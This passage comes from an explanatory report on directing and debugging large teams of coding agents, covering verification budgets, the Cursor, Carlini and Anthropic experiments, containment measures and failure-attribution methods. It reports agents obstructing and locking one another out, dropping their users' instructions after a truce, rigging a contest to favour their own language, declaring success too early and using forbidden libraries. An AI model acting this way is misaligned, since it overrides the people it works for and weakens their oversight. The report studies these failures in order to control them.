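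Software rarely divides into steps like the puzzle's, where an agent needs only a short description of the disks and two correct answers are identical. In a repository, the relevant information may be spread over many files, and two correct functions can have completely different text. A team could compare what the functions return for the same inputs, but it would need good test inputs. When an agent makes several decisions in one step, fewer of its complete answers match, so the expected cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

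Voting also fails when most attempts share a misunderstanding. Suppose the web shop's specification leaves out the unit and 60% of coders wrongly assume euros. A single attempt is right 40% of the time, but voting with k = 3 picks the correct version only 23% of the time. Voting suits small questions with a clear answer, such as whether a particular line of the shop's code calculates tax.

### Placing a few checks in the web shop

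Checks use money and tokens that could otherwise go to the work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a team that uses part of a fixed token budget for checks. In that model, a check helps if it prevents more failures than the agent would have avoided by using the same tokens on the work.

*Sherlock* (2025) prioritises checking the final step, then the first steps, and then the middle steps that receive input from the most other steps. In the web shop, this means checking the merged shop first, then the specification, and then the checkout, which uses both the specification and the basket.

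An owner can refine the order by estimating what each check saves:

expected saving = chance of a mistake × share the check catches × extra cost if found later

| Check | Chance of a mistake | Share caught | Extra cost if found later | Expected saving | Cost of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner confirms the specification's worked examples | 10% | 60% | $30 | $1.80 | $1.00 |
| Tests of the basket before the checkout coder starts | 5% | 80% | $8 | $0.32 | $0.10 |
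| Agent review of the basket instead of tests | 5% | 70% | $8 | $0.28 | $3.00 |
| Tests of the checkout before merging | 5% | 80% | $1 | $0.04 | $0.10 |
| Test purchases in the merged shop | 15% | 80% | $200 | $24.00 | $0.50 |

The figures are invented, apart from the price and approximate accuracy of the agent review. If the owner can run two checks, they should be the test purchases and the specification, as Sherlock's rule suggests. A third check should go to the basket rather than the checkout, because the checkout coder builds on the basket. A basket mistake found late would mean redoing both parts, while the test purchases would find a checkout mistake soon after merging.

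The agent review of the basket code isn't worth $3 at these prices, even before counting the cost of false alarms. A review could be worthwhile for the code that charges customers' cards, where a missed bug costs far more than $8. The owner should still have the reviewer provide a failing test for each bug it reports, and reject the code only after confirming that the test matches the specification.

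## Keeping a large group of agents under direction

The owner of the web shop can read everything that four agents produce, even if it takes an evening. Nobody can do that for eighty agents, let alone a thousand. Steering the agents, tracing what they did and stopping them all get harder as the number of agents, hours and changes increases.

### Steering when nobody reads every change

A person directing a group of agents has to know roughly what it is doing, and people read slowly. Doubrovkine (2026) described opening more than 20 pull requests a week with agents while working full time as an engineering manager, and found that human attention quickly became the bottleneck. Careful reading still works when changes arrive slowly. Engineers on .NET, Microsoft's platform for building software, received 878 pull requests from a coding agent in ten months, or about four per working day. Microsoft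 reports that they merged 535 and kept full responsibility for the result.

On 21 October 2026, nine engineers on another Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork, merged 1,211 pull requests. In an eight-hour day, that is one per engineer about every three and a half minutes, though the rate doesn't measure how many of the changes were good. Brekelmans (2026) explains in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* that automated checks and reviewing agents examined every change. The engineers wrote the specifications, set the security boundaries and concentrated on riskier changes and on cases where the checks disagreed. They directed the agents mostly through rules they had set beforehand.

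If the person directing the agents tells only one of them about a new rule, that agent has to persuade the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar test, in which groups of four agents discussed decisions such as whom to hire. The facts known to all four pointed to the wrong choice, while facts known only to individual agents pointed to the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. These weren't coding tasks, but the result is a good reason to send a new rule to every agent directly.

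### Tracing through millions of actions

A large group of agents can leave a complete record of its work that is too long for anyone to read. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, had a group of agents build a web browser from scratch. The agents made about 10 million tool calls in a week. A person reading one call per second without a break would need 116 days to read them all.

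Cursor logged every message, action and command output with a timestamp, and used its own agent to search the logs. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that major problems tended to recur across many agents, which made them easier to find. For example, Cursor found from the logs that many agents were slowing the system by running the same Git command at the same time. A single misreading, such as the one that turned cents into euros, does not create a repeated pattern in the logs.

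Agents join and leave during a long project, so later agents will know the reason for an early decision only if an earlier agent wrote it down where they will look.

### Stopping a group that is still working

The simplest way to stop an agent before it makes a mistake is to make it ask before it acts. Claude Code originally did this for commands and file changes, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as they received more of them. Experienced users more often let the agent run and interrupted it when it went wrong. Anthropic expects interrupting to work much less well with several agents, because the user has to notice the problem first.

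The browser project peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes) per hour. At that rate, if an owner takes ten minutes to notice a problem and halt the group, the agents will have made about 170 more commits, some of which build on the faulty one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as one of the dangers of large agent systems, where human oversight can reach its limit before anyone has time to intervene.

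Ending one agent's session may not stop the work. Many harnesses start a new session whenever one ends, so the owner needs a switch that stops the harness itself.

### Eighty agents building one game

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 agents each spent twelve hours building a text-based fantasy game. Every agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and could use a shared forum and repository. Anthropic tried five of its models.

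The games were all bad. They didn't run at a playable speed, and their interfaces were hard to understand. The experiment is more useful for showing how the agents worked together. Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that the group had merged by the end, and how much agents shared files. The sharing score for a file is the proportion that other agents wrote, and an agent's overall score gives more weight to files that the agent mostly wrote itself. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

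| Models | Pull requests merged | File sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large groups | Agents worked on the same files |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, the two oldest models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and left most of them unmerged. The agents' changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by each keeping to their own files. That makes merging easy, but somebody still has to check that the files fit together, as the invoice runs showed. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work.

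Anthropic also varied the instructions. It told some groups only to form teams and cooperate, gave others set teams such as programming, art and play testing, and had the rest take assignments from a chief executive agent. The results differed little. Giving one agent the title of coordinator had also changed little in Destefanis and Aste's teams, whereas the lead that did well in CooperBench's rerun had the concrete job of combining and testing the code.

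In an early version of the experiment, all the agents started at the same moment, and 18 out of 30 gave their branch (a separate line of changes in the repository) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The name clash is easy to fix, but thirty copies of one model with the same instructions may also make the same bad design decision, which is a larger problem. An owner can reduce this risk by giving agents different jobs from the start.

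### Three agents with incompatible orders

In another test, Anthropic gave three agents conflicting orders. All three ran the same model, and each had to port the same server program from Python to a different language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

The agents quickly assumed that the others were blocking them on purpose, and they began to obstruct one another. Some runs ended with one agent locking the others out, some with all but one giving up, and some with a truce, while others never settled. Agents running Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a lockout or stayed unsettled. More capable agents didn't always show restraint, since those running the Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

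Each agent understood its order, but no single program could satisfy all three. This failure differs from error propagation, in which one agent's mistake is passed on to others. Testing each agent's code against its own order wouldn't reveal the conflict, so someone has to compare the orders before the work starts.

A truce can also take a decision away from the owner. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between their programming languages, and the losing agents dropped their users' instructions. In one run, the agent working in Rust had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favor Rust. In other truces, the agents explained the clash and asked a person to step in, which was better for the people in charge.

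Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites research showing that a group of agents can fail to accept correction even when each agent in it does. In Anthropic's test, correcting one agent would have left the other two in conflict. Someone who runs all the agents is in a better position than three separate users would be, because they can withdraw two of the three orders. Reid and colleagues use the term "singular governance" for cases where one organisation has authority over every agent.

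### Large groups whose work hardly overlaps

Agents are much easier to direct when they don't rely on each other's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. If one agent missed a flaw, the others could continue unaffected.

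The group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Agents that worked independently, each in an assigned part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token because it could choose where to look. About half of its flaws were outside the core directories that the independent agents had to search, and within those directories Anthropic considers the two methods about equal per token. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so using both would find more than using either one.

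Dividing a mathematical proof among agents also works well if they can see what remains to be done. In September 2026, dozens of agents finished a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check step by step. Anthropic reports that several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. DAPLab (2026), the page of a Columbia University lab, adds that the agents had duplicated work. The successful attempt used a platform that records which statements depend on which others, so the agents could see which ones were ready to prove. A researcher occasionally told them what to do next.

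Two months later, a group of 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours without the platform or the researcher. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one lead and 999 helpers that claimed tasks and shared notes through a database. They had a list of 60 statements to prove and some finished pieces from the earlier project. Most importantly, they had a proof checker that could reject any incorrect step, whereas no tool can check a web shop that thoroughly.

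### A compiler built without a lead agent

A C compiler translates programs written in C into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Opus 4.6 wrote one in two weeks. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000.

The group had no lead agent and no way to send messages. It relied on the shared list of claimed tasks, and if two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. Most agents took the next most obvious problem, which worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests.

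Running sixteen agents in parallel stopped helping when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the central part of that operating system. This was effectively a single task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, and the sixteen made no more progress than one.

Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to divide the task. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the problem was in that selection. Compiling some of those files with GCC as well narrowed it down. This let the agents work on different bugs in different files.

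Carlini worked mostly on tests and feedback of this kind. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter checks on every commit, but some breakage continued. The finished compiler can build Linux and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Even with all optimisation turned off, GCC produces faster code. Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language, that calls the compiler "a competent textbook implementation". Carlini was still uneasy, because passing tests can make unfinished work look complete, and programmers may release code that no person has checked.

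### How Cursor changed its team structure

Cursor also began with equal agents that claimed their own tasks, but its arrangement failed. Every agent had to lock the same file to claim a task, and some kept the lock too long or failed to release it. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Carlini's agents had a separate file for each task, so one agent's claim didn't hold up the others. After Cursor removed the locks, its agents still made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems, since none of them was responsible for the whole browser.

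Cursor tried several structures before it found one that worked:

| Structure | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| One agent with a detailed plan | It lost track of the work and declared success too early. |
| Equal agents with a shared file | They waited for locks and avoided difficult tasks. |
| A planner, an executor in charge of workers, and a judge that decided whether to continue | The plan was too rigid, and the slowest worker held up the rest. |
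| One executor that planned, supervised, reviewed and merged | It had too many jobs. It stopped at random and did the workers' tasks itself. |

In the design that replaced these, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand a part of the project to another planner, which can divide that part again. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the repository, then sends a report to the planner that assigned the task, including any concerns and departures from the plan. Workers don't communicate with each other.

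Cursor also removed an integrator agent that had checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. One agent can merge and test everything for a team of four, but not for hundreds. Requiring perfect code at every commit doesn't scale either. When Cursor tried it, a single small error could halt the system while many agents rushed to fix it. Cursor then allowed some errors, and Lin reports, without giving a figure, that the error rate stayed small and steady, as the repair formula predicts when agents keep fixing old mistakes. Lin recommends a separate release branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the code and repairs it.

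Nobody had to intervene once a run had started, but people rewrote the instructions and the harness between runs. The first browser's architecture couldn't grow into a full product, which Lin blames on the original specification. Agents also used outside libraries in a browser they were supposed to build from scratch, until later instructions listed the forbidden ones.

### The same database, built twice

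In July 2026, Cursor compared its earlier system with an improved one by having each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The table shows the runs in which Grok 4.5 did both the planning and the coding.

| | Earlier system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 before Cursor paused it | Under 1,000 in four hours |
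| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

Most of the earlier system's activity was agents interfering with each other's work, though it looked far more productive than the improved system. Three of its 54 packages handled the database's query language. The improved system passed 80% of a hidden test suite after four hours and later passed all of it.

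Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes the changes Cursor made. Planners now make the design decisions themselves and ensure that no two parts of the group decide the same question. They record decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision includes a reference to it. A neutral agent settles merge conflicts. If a file grows too large, the system blocks changes to it until another agent has split it up. Cursor introduced these changes together, so the comparison can't show how much each one helped.

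Test scores can hide a loss of direction. With Claude Fable 5 as planner and a cheaper model as worker, the earlier and improved systems both eventually passed every test. But the earlier system needed 64,305 lines of code, more than six times as much to maintain as the improved system's 9,908.

### Limits to set before the start

People can't follow a large group of agents closely, so an owner has to build most of the control into the system before the agents begin, starting with their permissions. A sandbox that also restricts network access works even when nobody is watching. In Claude Code, it cut requests for approval by 84%. That figure doesn't measure harm prevented, but fewer requests leave people more attention for the important ones. An owner can also add an automatic filter on risky actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's filter stops about 83% of actions that go beyond what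 the user wanted, which is too few to rely on the filter alone. The 1,000 agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem had both protections, with no internet access and a check on every command and file edit before it ran. A separate monitor reviewed their actions afterwards.

Every shared resource, such as a file, a design decision or a server, should have one owner. The kernel bug that 16 agents fixed at once and the three clashing orders are examples of what happens without one. But ownership can be too strict. Cursor found that agents avoided core code even when it needed to change, so it let them make focused changes outside their own area if they left a comment explaining why. Code that depended on the old design then failed to compile, and the agents responsible for it found the comment and updated their code.

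The harness should enforce a budget of money, tokens and time, because agents don't keep track of these well. Carlini found that agents would spend hours running tests, so he gave them a quick option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. The lead agent in the Fermat project received 19 reminders of the time remaining, but these also encouraged it to keep going, so a fixed limit was still needed. Agents that share a resource also need a limit on their combined use. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, they made 2.4 million requests in one run, of which the system accepted 117. More than half of the 100-agent runs that Martin describes had to stop or restart because the agents shared one machine and exhausted its memory, disk or processor.

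A budget only caps the loss, so the group also needs earlier stopping points. Merge conflicts are a useful warning sign. In the earlier SQLite run, conflicts kept accelerating. Pausing the group when they rose for two half-hours in a row would probably have caught the problem sooner, although nobody has tested this. Cursor periodically restarted agents with fresh contexts because they drifted from the goal on long runs. A person can use these pauses to compare the work with the specification and to review risky changes as the Copilot Cowork engineers do.

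Finally, the agents' changes should be easy to undo. Separate branches and regular snapshots let the owner return to a working version without sorting through thousands of commits. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has a setting that lets an agent read and write files but not delete them. The evidence for these measures is mostly practical experience, since none of these projects compared groups with and without them. The safest course is not to give agents the access needed to take actions that can't be undone. In the web shop, the agents can build the whole checkout with a test payment account, so only the owner needs the key that charges real cards.

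## Tracing a failure to the agent and step that caused it

When a test purchase in the web shop fails, the agent whose code shows the error may have done exactly what another agent told it to. If the owner repairs only that code, the original mistake stays in place for the next agent that relies on it, so the owner has to work backwards from the failure to its cause.

### The decisive error

Researchers look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. Because of *error propagation*, correcting any one of several steps would often have been enough, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) selects the earliest of them. If the basket coder sends a wrong note and the checkout coder builds a wrong page from it, correcting either would save the order, but the note is the decisive error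 because it came first.

In a team of coding agents, one agent can introduce faulty code, a second can pass it on and a third can run it, as *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) points out. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed runs often finish without any error signal, so there may be no visible error to trace back from.

Most runs contain many mistakes that could explain a failure. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a dataset, partly made up of coding tasks, in which people marked 841 errors in 148 runs, an average of nearly six per run.

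*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses a different definition, the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a tester was supposed to catch the wrong note and didn't, the tester is at fault under this definition, because the run could still have recovered until the tester missed it. An owner can use the earlier definition to find the source of the mistake and this one to find the check that needs repair.

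### Fourteen types of failure

It helps to know what kinds of failure occur before looking for the cause of a particular one. The best-known list is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). Six experts read 150 traces (complete records of runs) that averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They started without fixed categories, named the problems they saw, and merged and split these categories until new traces added no more.

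Three annotators then labelled the same traces independently. Cemri and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that luck alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between annotators, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two annotators would agree on half the labels by chance and actually agree on 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88. In the first round, the annotators reached only 0.24. They discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions, then reached 0.92 and 0.84 in the next two rounds, on new traces. The published figure of 0.88 is the average of those two rounds. It shows that people who had worked out the definitions together could apply them consistently, which is easier than doing so from the written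 list alone.

A language model, given the definitions and some examples, then labelled a larger set of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Its agreement with the human experts was 0.77. The table shows each type's share of all the failures the model recorded.

| Group | Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| System design | Disobeying the agent's role | 1.5% |
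| System design | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| System design | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| System design | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Between agents (32.3%) | Restarting a conversation for no reason | 2.2% |
| Between agents | Not asking for missing information | 6.8% |
| Between agents | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Between agents | Withholding information | 0.9% |
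| Between agents | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Between agents | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Checking (23.5%) | Ending the work too early | 6.2% |
| Checking | Missing or incomplete checks | 8.2% |
| Checking | Wrong checks | 9.1% |

A single agent can also repeat steps or disobey a requirement, so these shares don't show how much of the damage comes from teamwork.

Three of the seven frameworks write software, and they failed in different ways. HyperAgent, which fixes GitHub issues, failed mostly by repeating steps and checking its work incorrectly. On small programs, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups but about 1.5 times as many in checking, probably because ChatDev has separate phases for review and testing. ChatDev's checks could still be shallow. When asked for a chess game that accepts standard notation such as "Qd4",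 it produced one that required pairs of coordinates.

Cemri and colleagues then changed ChatDev in response to their findings. Clearer roles raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and a redesign with a stronger final check raised it by 15.6. These gains show that the list can suggest useful repairs, but not that its labels identify causes, because each change affected the whole system. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues more generally that reading a finished run isn't enough to distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely happened in the same run. This objection would also apply to the labels Khatua and colleagues gave to failed pairs of agents.

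Successful runs offer a partial test, and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used them with three newer models:

| Model | Wrong checks in failed runs | Wrong checks in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Repeated steps, the most common type in the older collection, hardly distinguished failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, they appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. Some repetition may be part of exploring a problem, so an owner who tried to eliminate it might gain very little.

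The older frequencies come from models such as GPT-4o and are now mainly of historical interest. Team designs have changed too. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that three of the fourteen types (lost conversation history, restarted conversations and repeated steps) don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Together they made up about a fifth of the failures in the table. The argument is doubtful for repeated steps, since Bai and colleagues found that single agents repeat their own work.

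### Asking a model to find the step

Reading a log of thousands of lines is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the cause of a failure. The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and a method has to identify both from the log. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

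The original dataset came with three simple methods. A model can read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stop at the first decisive mistake it sees, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contains the mistake. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran these three methods and four newer ones on current models, and compared them with their own. The results below are for GLM-5.2.

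| Method | Correct agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| ErrorProbe, which traces back from symptoms | 59.8% | 43.5% | 65.2% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

DeFA first records which steps used the output of which earlier steps. It then lists the steps that may have broken a requirement, traces each one back to its sources and forward to its effects, and looks for the correction that would have made the run succeed. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent compared two rankings at step 16, and the team gave the wrong count at step 19. The table was correct, but the second agent had left out one of its films, so DeFA identified step 16 as the cause, as the experts did.

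These are the best results on the full dataset, though *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports almost the same, 72.3% for the agent and 50.0% for the step. DeFA's advantage is also much smaller when a person only needs to know roughly where to look. Reading the whole log at once came within three steps of the one that caused the failure nearly as often as DeFA did, and slightly more often with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

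Accuracy is much higher on a newer dataset, *Who&When Pro*, which contains 12,326 failures with a known cause. Each failure was created by replaying a successful run up to some step, inserting an error and letting the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset includes only errors that turned success into failure. On 300 of these runs, DeFA found the exact step 80.3% of the time. Simply reading the whole log reached 69.7%, compared with 17.9% on Who&When, so most of the improvement comes from the data. Inserted errors may stand out more than natural ones, as the deliberate bugs did in McAllister and colleagues' experiments.

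A method can score high without reading anything, by always blaming the last step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found collections in which the last step is the right answer 67% to 96% of the time. Someone choosing an attribution tool should ask how much it improves on that rule.

### Testing an explanation by replay

All these scores measure agreement with a label, and the label may be wrong. A more direct test is to restart the run from an earlier state and see what happens.

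Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restored failed runs of single coding agents on SWE-bench Verified at many steps and let the agent continue repeatedly from each one to estimate its chance of success from there. A sudden drop in that chance shows where the run went wrong. They then asked four frontier models to mark the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs. At 66% of the marked steps, the chance of success didn't drop at all, and only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 steps tested.

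Abandoning a run at the measured point and starting again raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%. Starting again at the step a model had marked lowered it by 3 to 8 points.

However, this test can miss a mistake that the agent makes every time. Suppose an agent misreads the word "total" whenever it reaches step 10. Its chance of success is already zero at step 9, so the chance doesn't drop at step 10, even though correcting that step would save the run. Letting the agent retry a step shows whether it had bad luck there, but someone has to correct the step to find out whether it caused the failure.

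*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested corrections on back-office jobs for a simulated online shop, such as refunds and product recalls. A model reads a failed run and chooses one action to replace. The system restores the state just before that action, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue, repeating this five times. It also runs five continuations with the original action as a placebo, because an agent may succeed on a second try without help. Replaying an unchanged action at a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time.

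Grok 4.7 did best of the 13 models. Its corrections raised success by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, although the differences between the models could all be due to chance. In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Seven models rewrote that email, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five for the placebo. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and the success rate fell from three in five to zero.

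Replay takes a lot of computation and is sometimes impossible. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations per failure, and they could exactly reproduce only 74% of the runs they tried, because some programs print different values each time. It makes sense to find a few suspect steps by reading through the run and to use replay only on those.

### A procedure for the owner

1. **Log every hand-off.** The log needs the exact text or code that the receiving agent got, the version of the repository and specification, each agent's context, the model and its settings, and the replies from outside services. Without these, the owner can read about the failure but can't return to the state before it.

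2. **Find the first artefact that contradicts the specification.** An artefact is whatever an agent passes on in a hand-off. The owner reads the artefacts in order, starting with the earliest. In a long log, a model's guess or the risk scores of Ganguly and colleagues can suggest where to look first.

3. **Correct that artefact and nothing else.** The owner restores the team to the moment before the hand-off, replaces the artefact and lets the agents continue. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) explains why this is better than rerunning the whole job, in which later steps may change for unrelated reasons.

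4. **Repeat with and without the correction.** The original artefact serves as the placebo. Both versions should start from the same state and run the same number of times.

Suppose a test customer orders two mugs at 800 cents each with a 10% discount code and collects them in person. The interface written earlier gives the right price, 1440 cents including tax. The shop charges 1728, and the test purchase fails. The log contains five hand-offs:

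| Hand-off | Artefact | Agrees with the specification |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner to everyone | The specification, with 1440 as an example | Yes |
| 2. Basket coder to the repository | Code that returns 1440 | Yes |
| 3. Basket coder to checkout coder | A note that `amount_cents` excludes tax | No |
| 4. Checkout coder to tester | A page that adds 20% tax and charges 1728 | No |
| 5. Tester to owner | A report that approves 1728 | No |

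The wrong charge first appears on the checkout page, but the note is the first artefact that contradicts the specification. The owner replays the run from each of the last three hand-offs, 20 times with the artefact corrected and 20 times without. With invented numbers, the results could look like this:

| Corrected artefact | Passes with the correction | Passes without it |
|---|---|---|
| The note | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
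| The checkout page | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| The tester's report | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Each of the three corrections would have saved the order, so the decisive error is the earliest one, the note. Correcting the note raised the success rate by 65 percentage points, give or take about 23. In the five runs that passed without the correction, the checkout coder or the tester went back to the specification and noticed the contradiction.

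Five runs with the correction and five without it would have been too few. If four had passed with it and one without it, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Canale and Soulis could use five runs because they averaged over 62 failures.

To decide what to repair, the owner then reruns the basket coder 20 times from the state just before it wrote the note. If 16 of those runs pass, the faulty note was an occasional slip, and a check at this hand-off is the best remedy. If only four pass, the basket coder usually misreads the interface, so its instructions or the specification need changing. Either way, the tester also needs attention, because it approved a price that contradicts the example in the specification.

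### Failures without a single cause

Sometimes two errors are each enough to ruin the result. If the checkout page had also added a delivery charge to an order the customer was collecting, correcting only the note or removing only the charge would still leave the wrong price. Since neither replay would fix the price, the owner might wrongly rule out both errors. When single corrections fail, the next step is to correct the suspected errors together.

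*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides responsibility in such cases with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each correction adds across all possible orders of making the corrections. Here all the improvement comes with the second correction, and each error is corrected second in one of the two orders, so each gets half the responsibility. With many suspected errors, there are soon too many combinations to test them all.

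The procedure also finds nothing when every artefact agrees with the specification. In the invoice runs that Destefanis and Aste describe, each agent followed its own instruction, and the failure came from the boundary between their tasks, which nobody was responsible for. Replaying the job with both rounding instructions given to one agent could confirm this, but it would test a different division of work rather than a corrected step. If the specification leaves out the unit, no later artefact contradicts it, and the owner has to compare the specification with what the shop was supposed to do.

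Other failures happen because an agent didn't do something it needed to. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs, only 66 contained an action that put the goal out of reach. In the others, the agent stopped while it could still have finished. An owner can test such a failure by replacing the final step with the missing action. In ReplayRCA, when a model itself chose the final step as the one to correct, the correction worked 90% of the time, mostly because one action was missing at the end.

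Experts can also disagree for good reasons about which step caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lets several steps count as causes, because annotators make different assumptions about how the team should have done the job. In the shop, one person may blame the basket coder's note, and another may blame the planner for allowing private notes about an interface that was already written down. Replay can show that fixing either one would have helped, but the owner has to decide which fix should become a rule.

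Two of the 20 runs with a corrected note still failed. Identical runs of a team can end differently, so a single failure may not be worth tracing. The owner's time is better spent collecting failures and looking for causes that recur. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) did this for 263 failures, giving each a main label for the earliest mistake the evidence supported and extra labels for problems such as weak tests. A smaller collection can also be useful. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), random samples of 50 failed runs contained all the broad categories found in 3,211, and about 81% of the detailed ones.
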